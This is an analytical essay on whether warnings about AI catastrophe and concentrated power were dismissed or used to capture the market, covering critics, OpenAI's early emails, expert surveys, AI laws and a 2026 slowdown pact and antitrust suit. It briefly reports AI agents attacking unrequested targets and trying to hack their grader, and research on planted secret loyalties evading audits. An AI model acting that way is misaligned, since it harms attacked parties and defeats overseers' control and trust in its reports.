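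### LeCun's case that fear would close the field

LeCun argues that if politicians believe AI research could end the world, they will want to regulate the research itself. Large companies can afford lawyers, licences and safety tests, but a university or a small open-source project often can't. Some of the rules he expected would be especially hard on open models. A developer who is liable for every misuse of a model, including misuse of versions that strangers have altered, would be foolish to publish it. The developer also can't easily keep a remote kill switch in a model that runs on someone else's computer.

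Open models would therefore disappear, and a few companies from the American West Coast and China would supply everybody's AI. LeCun expected people to get most of their information through AI systems, so these companies would "control people's entire digital diet". He thought this would threaten democracy and cultural diversity.

The argument works even if the people warning of extinction are sincere, which makes it stronger than an accusation of lying. It also doesn't require opposing all regulation. In November 2023 LeCun wrote that regulating products was fine, and even necessary where lives depended on them, as with driving assistance. He objected to rules on research and development, particularly "arbitrary limits on computation levels".

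His main prediction depended on governments regulating open-source AI "out of existence". That had not happened by December 2026, so the prediction remains untested. Developers were still publishing open-weight models, and Trump had told the UN that he would not stifle the technology.

The geographic concentration that LeCun feared has partly come about. The three leading developers of closed models have their headquarters in California, and the best open-weight model comes from China. Open research was never banned, so the cost of training and the supply of chips are better explanations. His argument leaves out the possibility that, if frontier models keep getting more expensive, a few companies come to dominate even in a country with no AI rules.

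The release of Claude Mythos Preview supports him more, because fear did narrow access to AI when Anthropic kept that model from the public. But the fear was of misuse, thousands of software flaws supported it, and Anthropic acted before any regulator required it to.

LeCun also accused doomers of wanting a monopoly, which is unfair to some of the people he might have in mind. Davidson and colleagues, for instance, want armies to have several suppliers. But they would also give hacking tools to defenders first, and LeCun could fairly ask who would choose the defenders.

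### What an attack on the speaker can show

Many uses of the label come with no argument about AI. Andreessen wrote that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers" and compared their movement to an apocalyptic cult. Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" is an accusation about money, and so is much of Strom's article. Whether the companies use fear to shape the rules in their favour doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

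Attacks on the motives of people who issue warnings can weaken their testimony. The Statement on AI Risk is one sentence and a list of names, with no argument, so its force comes almost entirely from the credibility of its signers. If some of them would profit from the alarm, readers have good reason to give their signatures less weight. If a person would have issued the same warning whether or not it was true, the warning is no evidence either way, so readers should ignore it rather than believe the opposite.

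Arguments that other people can check are much less vulnerable. A critic can dispute the figures behind Davidson and colleagues' estimate of how many AI workers one company could run, but learning who funded the research wouldn't change the result.

Andreessen seemed to know this. He wrote that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and he went on to argue against most of the warnings.

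Critics of the warnings can also be suspected of financial motives. The writer Alan Jacobs pointed out, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, that Andreessen gets richer if AI succeeds. Meta also stood to gain from open models because it could sell services around them, although The Decoder thought LeCun probably meant what he said, since he was eminent enough to choose his employer. When the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that large technology companies were creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source, Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.

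Other critics attack the attitude of the people giving the warning. Andreessen said he wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. LeCun said that companies which trusted only themselves to develop AI safely had a "superiority complex", according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Fear or arrogance could lead someone to exaggerate a probability, but a frightened person can still be right, so we have to judge the warning by the reasons given for it.

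Critics have also objected to the effects of warnings. In May 2026 LeCun called warnings about AI "extremely destructive", Fortune (2026) reported. He said that a small proportion of high school students were rather depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction, and he urged them to go to college anyway. Sacks's claim that pessimism could make America lose its lead is also an objection to the effects of warnings. If LeCun is right about the students, people should be careful to state how likely they think a disaster is, but the students' depression doesn't show that the warnings are false, because a true warning can be just as depressing.

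Trump's comparison with climate change is about the speakers' record. A bad record does count against a forecaster, so the argument could be fair if the same people had made the earlier predictions and those predictions had failed, but neither condition holds up well. Borenstein traced the "12 years" remark to a 2018 UN report about the danger of warming beyond 1.5°C in the long term, which is very different from predicting that everyone would be dead. Guterres has warned about both climate change and AI, but Hinton, Altman and Amodei are not known for climate predictions.

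### Dangers that have not arrived yet

People who warn about AI often reply that a danger is not disproved just because it hasn't happened yet. That is true, but how much the lack of harm so far should reassure us depends on what they predicted would happen by now.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that some company will eventually build a runaway lead, and you haven't seen one yet. One forecaster says that if such a lead is coming, there was an 80% chance of seeing it by now. The chance that it is coming but late is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the chance that it will never come is still 0.5, so your estimate should fall to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%. Another forecaster says that, if the lead is coming, there was only a 5% chance of seeing it by now. The same calculation then gives 0.475 ÷ 0.975, or about 49%, so your estimate should barely change.

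Sacks treated the doomers as if they had all made the first kind of forecast. In his post, he named no forecaster and gave no date by which the takeoff should have happened. Davidson's estimate, for example, was about what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research, so the competition of August 2025 is almost no evidence against it.

Suppose someone predicts a runaway lead but treats every possible observation as consistent with the prediction. If companies stay level, they say the takeoff has not started, and if one falls behind, they say it must be hiding its best model. Your estimate would stay at 50% forever, because no observation could count for or against the theory. It would be unreasonable to ask a government to act on a warning like that.

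Andreessen challenged people who warn of extinction by asking, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He complained that they mostly answered that nobody could prove extinction wouldn't happen. He is right to reject that answer when they give it.

Evidence could count against at least parts of the warning about concentration. If AI takes over most research at the leading companies and their rivals still match each new model within a few months, the theory of a runaway lead is probably wrong. If auditors learn to find nearly every secret loyalty that researchers plant in test models, coups that depend on such loyalties become much less plausible. So far the audit results favour the warning, since the auditors in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* missed most of the planted loyalties.

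The overall probability is harder to test than the separate steps. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, so the absence of a coup would barely count against his estimate, and a coup would not prove it right. Because of this weakness in the forecast, the separate steps deserve more attention than the total. An army or a legislature can also act on those steps before the outcome is known.

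### How close the label came to concentration

Neither Andreessen's essay nor Sacks's August post mentions AI-enabled coups, and *AI-Enabled Coups* appeared two years after Andreessen wrote his essay. But each man rejected something that the warning about concentration can depend on.

Andreessen rejected the fear that the owners of AI would take all the wealth and leave everyone else with nothing. He called it a Marxist fallacy and later listed "inequality-generating AI" among the "ungrounded panics" that should not hold America back. He did not use the word *doomer* for this fear, which concerned wealth rather than who governs. But owners taking the wealth is the first step in the gradual route to concentrated power, so this is the closest his essay comes to dismissing the concentration warning.

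Andreessen argued that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and used the money to build cheaper cars, which made Elon Musk the richest man in the world. Andreessen expected AI companies to compete in the same way until everyone could afford AI, and he thought customers would receive most of the benefit.

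He was largely right about access to ordinary models, which are cheap and have many suppliers. But a company does not always gain by selling its best model. It might earn more by using the model for its own research, or decide, as Anthropic did with Mythos, that a wide release would be too dangerous. Buying a product also gives customers no control over its maker, just as people who buy Musk's cars have no say in how he uses his fortune.

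Sacks did apply the doomer label to a prediction of extreme concentration. The narrative he rejected was about one AI "leaving others in the dust", which is also how Davidson and colleagues think a small group might gain exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. He said the prediction had failed so far, but he didn't say the outcome would be harmless. In the same post, he called the lack of a monopoly good news because he thought winner-take-all markets were "more likely to produce Orwellian outcomes".

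Strom agrees even more with the people he mocks. He dismisses rogue AI as a cinematic danger that is easy to sell, but warns that whoever controls the software around a model can decide what its users take to be real. Strom blames Democrats and AI executives, while Hadshar blames no party in her story about Apex AI, but both fear that too few people will control the answers. Both also think having more models to choose from offers some protection, and Strom favours open-weight models because no single company can filter them all.

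## Was the warning about concentration in fact dismissed?

Hardly anyone has dismissed the warning that a few people could end up controlling advanced AI. Andreessen, LeCun and Sacks, who mock doomers, all give a version of it. Experts rate such concentration of power among the most serious risks of AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have repeated the warning. But the companies have only partly acted on it, and the main AI laws do little about it.

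People can dismiss a warning by calling it alarmist, by ignoring it, or by agreeing with it and carrying on as before. The first is the easiest to find because it leaves a record, but there are few recorded examples for the warning about concentration. Even the closest examples, remarks by Andreessen and Sacks, did not respond to the claim that a small group could use obedient AI to take over a state. The evidence for the other two would be in what people did after they heard the warning, and in the work nobody has done.

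### The "AGI dictatorship" emails

One of the earliest warnings came from inside OpenAI. In 2017 it was a small non-profit trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at most tasks. Its leaders had realised that the computing power would cost billions of dollars, so they were negotiating with Elon Musk, their co-chair and funder, about forming a company that could raise the money. Emails from the negotiations came to light through Musk's later lawsuit, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, and OpenAI (2024) published many of them in its own defence.

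Musk wanted more than half the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control of the board. In an email of 13 September he proposed to appoint four directors and give the other founders three seats. He expected the board to grow to about 16 members, which would reduce his influence to 25%. But nobody could join unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, Musk's four directors would have had a majority, and any two of them could have preserved it by blocking new members.

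A week later two of the co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk and Altman that they had nearly made a mistake. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could create such a dictatorship, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

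The email was private, so it is hard to explain as public relations. Sutskever and Brockman had a stake in the outcome, since they were arguing about who would run an organisation they had helped to found, but they also offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire. The warning led OpenAI's leaders to turn down terms they had nearly accepted.

They were less worried about one organisation getting far ahead. In July Sutskever had written that OpenAI needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and suggested that exclusive access to one start-up's chips could provide it. By September he and Brockman had admitted they had been careless about what control of AGI would mean for the world, because it had seemed arrogant to plan for success.

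OpenAI then wrote the concern into its 2018 charter, promising to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, but capped their returns and put the company under the non-profit's control. Altman later told Musk that the board could also cancel all the equity if safety required it.

These safeguards turned out to be weaker than they looked. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The board's legal power over the chief executive was not enough to keep him out. The employees had more power than the board, and they would lose it if AI could do their work. In October 2025 OpenAI also dropped the cap on investors' returns, although the non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

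### Two chief executives agree

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns of the deliberate use of AI to seize power, and of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the political influence they would bring. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei and Anthropic's other co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In a podcast interview that February, Amodei said that chance had played a part in who came to lead the big AI companies. He said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power, which had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident".

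In April, hours after an attacker threw a firebomb at his house, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified and that "AI has to be democratized; power cannot be too concentrated", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported.

Anthropic has acted on the warning. Its constitution forbids Claude to help with power grabs, and the company gave up government business to keep its limits on military AI. But Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, and the founders' pledge to give away money does not change who controls the company. Someone with $50 billion who gives away 80% still has $10 billion, and usually decides which causes receive the other $40 billion.

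The concentration that made Amodei uncomfortable has continued, partly through his own company's success. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $30 billion in April 2026, according to Axios. That month the company also restricted access to Mythos to organisations it chose, though for good security reasons.

Altman's word "democratized" could mean several things. Hundreds of millions of people can use OpenAI's products, which spreads the benefits of AI. But they can't inspect the company's unreleased models or find out what instructions its executives give those models. Outsiders are also learning less about the models that companies do release. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported that scores on an index of developers' transparency had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that the most capable models were the least transparent.

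Both chief executives accepted the warning, and Anthropic took steps that cost it money. But neither company has given outsiders a reliable way to overrule its leaders, which Sutskever and Brockman's 2017 argument seems to require. A chief executive might answer that a company that gave up control alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. That could be true, but if so, we can't count on the companies to solve the problem, however sincere their leaders are.

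### What 272 experts thought

The most detailed evidence of expert opinion comes from a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts in 37 countries from universities, companies, governments and civil society. Between September and November 2025, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated 24 kinds of risk, taken from a review of 74 earlier frameworks. That review already included "power centralization" as a category, so people who catalogue AI risks had not overlooked it.

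For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Suppose an expert gave 20 points to catastrophic, 35 to severe, 30 to substantial, 10 to minor and 5 to negligible. That would mean a 20% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 0.20 × 5 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.55. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks, then assuming that governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts.

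These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity without new measures | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance of catastrophe with new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
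| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Power centralisation came fourth out of 24, but only 0.02 points behind the top three, a gap too small to matter. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at about 17% without new measures and 9% with them. They therefore took concentration about as seriously as misalignment, the danger people most often associate with doomers.

They also expected the risk from power centralisation to be hard to reduce. They thought new measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from racing between developers by more than half, but would cut the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits.

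Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. That is almost twice the 12.5% (3 ÷ 24) expected if the experts had chosen at random, though more than three-quarters of them left it out of their top three.

The 18% estimate covers more than the chance of dictatorship. The study's definition of power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused losses above $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A monopolist that overcharged its customers by $25 billion a year would pass the financial threshold within five years, even if it never interfered with an election. Experts could therefore have given 18% whether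 they had that monopolist or a coup in mind.

The panel may also have been unusually worried, since many of the experts volunteered. For the ratings in the table, they judged only risks they said they knew about, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They also found more disagreement about power centralisation than about dangers such as cybercrime, where people can base their estimates on past cases. These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages. The question about top concerns allows a more reliable comparison, because everyone answered it and saw all 24 risks.

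### What researchers mention unprompted

The results of a much larger survey seem at first to be different. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses in the summer of 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" When they sorted the answers into categories, only 3.9% were about the concentration of power.

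Researchers could name only one worry each, so even the most common, malicious use, appeared in just 10.6% of answers. Misinformation appeared in 8.8% and existential risk in 3.4%. A low share for concentration of power therefore doesn't show that researchers were indifferent to it.

Related categories included inequality (3.8% of answers), the pursuit of profit (3.2%), and the conduct of large technology companies (2.1%). Together with concentration, these make up at most 13% of answers, and probably less, because one answer could belong to several categories. A majority of the researchers also agreed that the technology industry has too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Many seem to object to corporate control without regarding it as the worst thing about AI.

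The research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its 2024 survey covered people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the headline results: the researchers found the future of AI uncertain and unsafe, and expected advanced AI sooner than before. These results include little about who would control it.

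The previous year's survey came closer to the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers how much concern different scenarios deserved. More than half thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was appropriate about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and about AI making inequality worse. Neither scenario is quite the same as concentration of AI power. For example, an existing dictator can use AI for surveillance without having better AI than anyone else.

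The gap between 3.9% and more than half comes mostly from the form of the question. A researcher can believe that authoritarian control deserves extreme concern and still name misinformation as the biggest worry. Asking people to rate a list shows what they take seriously once someone mentions it, while an open question shows what is already on their minds. Concentration ranks high when it is on the list and low when the question is open, as we would expect if researchers accept the warning but seldom think about it.

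O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's surveys treat researchers as forecasters and ask them for probabilities of catastrophe, which hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. The dispute matters a great deal for estimates of extinction but less here, because researchers can report that a danger worries them without being good at predicting the future.

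All these surveys are good evidence about whether experts take concentration seriously, but weak evidence about how likely it is. That depends partly on questions that machine learning research doesn't prepare people to answer, such as how often armies stay loyal.

Researchers seem to worry more about concentration when they are thinking about very advanced AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They most often raised concerns about the concentration of power and about AI speeding up progress out of public view. The interviews were about automated research, so both concerns were likely to come up, and 25 people are too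 few to represent the field. But the interviewees know more than most people about what happens inside the leading companies.

### Diplomats and the public

Specialists in foreign policy also expect AI companies to gain power. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 of them about the year 2035. Almost 70% thought the leading AI companies would be the world's most powerful actors other than states, according to Brandt and Segal in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Regulatory capture was among their main worries.

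About 46% of them thought frontier AI would stay in a few hands, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to develop it. Brandt and Segal suggest that the first group expects the best models to remain very expensive, and the second expects some breakthrough to make them cheap. The second group disagrees with the warning based on a view of the technology, which doesn't require calling anyone a doomer.

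Even so, 75% expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states. Since 54% expected frontier AI to spread, at least 29% of the experts (54 + 75 − 100) must have expected non-state actors to gain this leverage even with many AI developers.

The public's view is harder to judge. In a 2023 government survey, people in Britain chose disinformation, the use of their data without consent, and cybercrime as the main ways AI could harm them. These are all harms to individuals, and we can't tell from these answers whether the public has rejected the warning about concentration or never heard it.

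A useful poll would have to separate the fear of concentrated power from related fears. Clearer Thinking's study of people's concerns about AI lists authoritarian control, inequality and the concentration of power as separate items. It describes concentration as making those who control the most advanced AI much more powerful than everyone else. One person could strongly fear that outcome but have no objection to billionaires, while another could hate inequality but trust the companies with the technology. Both would give the same answer to a poll that asks only whether AI is dangerous, or whether the government should regulate it.

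### Laws written for weapons and accidents

The main AI laws address concentration of power mostly by accident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice that explains how to comply singles out four: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The Act does restrain governments in some ways by banning social scoring and restricting police use of live facial recognition. But it exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to an army of robots trained to obey a president.

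California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve something like a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A bloodless coup by an AI following its developer's instructions would probably not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature also passed in 2025, also focuses on deaths, injuries and costly damage.

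Parts of the Californian law could help anyway. It protects employees who report serious dangers, so an engineer who discovered a secret loyalty would be safer reporting it. It also requires large developers to summarise for the state the risks of using their models internally. Finally, the law plans a public computing cluster, which would give researchers some computing power that no AI company controls, though far less than a frontier developer has in its data centres.

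Official reports have discussed concentration more directly. The first International AI Safety Report, which a panel chaired by Bengio published in January 2025, has a section on market concentration. The section deals mainly with the risk that one flaw could make hospitals, banks and utilities all fail at once if they rely on the same few models. This risk is a good reason to want more suppliers, but it is different from the risk of a supplier using its position to rule.

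Lawmakers may have had sensible reasons for these choices. A court can establish that a model helped someone make a pathogen, but "too much power" is hard to define and depends on who is judging. Older laws also cover part of the problem, since competition authorities can block mergers and constitutions already forbid coups. But competition law deals with markets rather than political power, and constitutions are usually enforced by officials and soldiers, whom AI could replace.

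The US government took the power of AI companies very seriously when one of them, Anthropic, obstructed it. But its actions against Anthropic moved control to a few officials without creating a check on them, so the government heeded the warning about AI companies but not about itself.

The experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey had little confidence that governments would do better. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with AI, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. Brandt and Segal also point out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies joined world leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026 to discuss how to govern AI. An accident might well lead to rules to prevent accidents, but it is less clear what would lead to rules against the concentration of power. The clearest proof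 of that danger would be a successful seizure of power, and the people who had seized it would then control what rules were made.

### A few dozen people

The best evidence that the problem is neglected is Hadshar's estimate that only a few dozen people work on it. The panel that rated the risk for Saeri and colleagues had several times as many members.

This is one researcher's estimate of a field without clear boundaries, and it would be far higher if it included everyone whose work might make an AI-enabled coup harder. Competition lawyers, election monitors and anti-corruption campaigners all resist concentrated power, even if they never think about advanced AI, and so do many critics of technology companies.

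But some of the work requires people who understand AI and are concerned about who commands it. A competition lawyer can oppose a merger between two developers but probably can't test a model for secret loyalties. An election monitor has no access to the rules a drone follows when its commander breaks the law. If only a few dozen people work on such questions, one funder's decision or a few resignations could set the field back badly.

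The neglect may have ordinary causes, rather than a belief that the warning is foolish. Many safety researchers joined the field because of misalignment, while experts on coups rarely study machine learning. Researchers inside AI companies are well placed to study secret loyalties, but they would need to guard against their own employers, among others. Because of this neglect, a government that wanted to audit every military AI system for hidden loyalties would now have trouble finding enough people who knew how.

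## Are warnings of catastrophe a bid to control the market?

The warnings are mostly not a bid to control the market, judging by what the people who give them have said and done over many years. But AI companies can believe their own warnings and still ask for rules that protect them from competition. Anthropic's proposals for legislation would spare small companies, and one proposal would slow the leading developer most. The companies' request for an exemption from competition law is much harder to defend, because it would let rivals agree on how fast to improve their products.

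### How a safety rule can protect a large company

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. Companies know more about their products than officials do, so officials ask them for advice, and the resulting rules tend to favor the companies that gave it. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares AI to medicine, where the makers of new drugs, if they designed the approval process for generics, could make it so expensive that no generics reached the market.

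Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it and hardly notice. A company with $20 million in revenue would spend half of it, and would probably close or sell itself to a larger rival. The large company might even gain from the law, since losing a competitor could be worth more to it than the $10 million it spends.

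Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 has two thresholds. It applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Those large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, for example, while smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. If the invented $10 million cost applied only to large developers, the burden would look like this:

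| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | Cost as a share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $100 million | 10% | 0% |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the threshold, no company pays more than 2% of its revenue. A company with $499 million in revenue would lose money by earning another $2 million, because it would then owe the $10 million, but a fast-growing company is unlikely to limit its growth for that reason.

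The compute threshold also excludes most start-ups. Running at 40% of their top speed, 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁶ calculations. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost roughly $70 million. A company with $20 million in revenue could train such a model only with investors' money. As computing gets cheaper, however, a fixed threshold will cover smaller and smaller developers unless the legislature raises it.

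Thresholds don't help with every kind of capture. A law can require the tests that one company already runs, so that only its rivals have to change. Officials who approve models case by case can favour companies they know. And if the leading companies agree to slow down together, whichever is ahead stays ahead.

### From a resignation to a lawsuit

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture almost a year before anyone proposed pacing. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI. Sacks replied on X that the company was using fear-mongering as part of a sophisticated capture strategy, and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said harmed start-ups. Amodei answered that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. That answers the charge well for SB 53's strictest duties, though not for every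 law a state might pass.

Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker had said on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that, according to people he trusted, Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker's claim was hearsay, but it explains why some investors suspected Anthropic of wanting more than safe AI.

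In June Anthropic suggested that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It did so days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

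The idea made little progress until 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that Coxon hadn't told people what to do about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, added that most of his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone.

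On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

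Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
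3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second were legally difficult and needed government support.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, lists Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters and Huang as the dissenter. OpenAI also promised to accept embedded evaluators, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. It put off selling shares to the public that year while it worked on safety, according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, but Anthropic went ahead with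 its own sale.

Sacks responded that the companies should slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. He preferred to discipline them through product liability lawsuits by people harmed by AI, rather than require them to get approval for their models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

But Amodei had asked in his essay for a narrow waiver from competition law, which he said companies would need before they could have certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

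On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case on public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses, and treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

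### Why rivals may not agree to slow down

The lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the harm such an agreement does to competition against its benefits. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could put a joint pause in this category.

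An agreement among AI companies to limit competition might be illegal even if its motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would be making a similar argument about a much larger danger.

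Felstead illustrates the problem with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer whose frontier model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once someone has found a way to make such models safe. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the scheme carries little legal risk, but the companies have little reason to expect each other to stop. The pause is much more likely to hold if they sign a contract, check on each other and punish anyone who cheats, but the contract and the checks would also be excellent evidence of an illegal agreement.

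Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

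Making both requests doesn't prove much about anyone's sincerity. Felstead points out that if a law ordered every frontier developer to stop at certain danger levels, the companies could obey it without making an agreement, so they would hardly need an exemption. But Congress is slow, and a company that expected a dangerous model within a year might want to talk to its rivals before a law passed.

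### A truce that would save money

The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Matt Stoller, a writer on monopolies, published *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), which accuses AI executives of engineering a slow-motion panic. Stoller admits that the technology is improving and that there have been some dangerous incidents. But he notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a valuation in the trillions of dollars, although the leading AI companies were probably not profitable and faced fierce competition from each other and from cheaper Chinese models.

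In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2026) argues that a slowdown could help such companies because customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost. When Anthropic released a major update, many of OpenAI's best customers moved to Claude. Each company therefore has to keep paying for better models just to keep its customers. It could stop only if its rivals agreed to stop competing too, which is illegal, and even then Chinese open-weight models would keep improving. Doctorow suspects that the companies are using fear of superintelligence to get the government to solve both problems.

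Suppose two companies split the market evenly and each spends $10 billion a year on new models. If they agree to cut their spending to $5 billion each, neither company's products fall behind the other's, so customers have no reason to switch, and each company saves $5 billion a year without having to raise its prices. The agreement would save them just as much if both sincerely feared AI, so competition authorities have good reason to distrust it whatever the companies believe.

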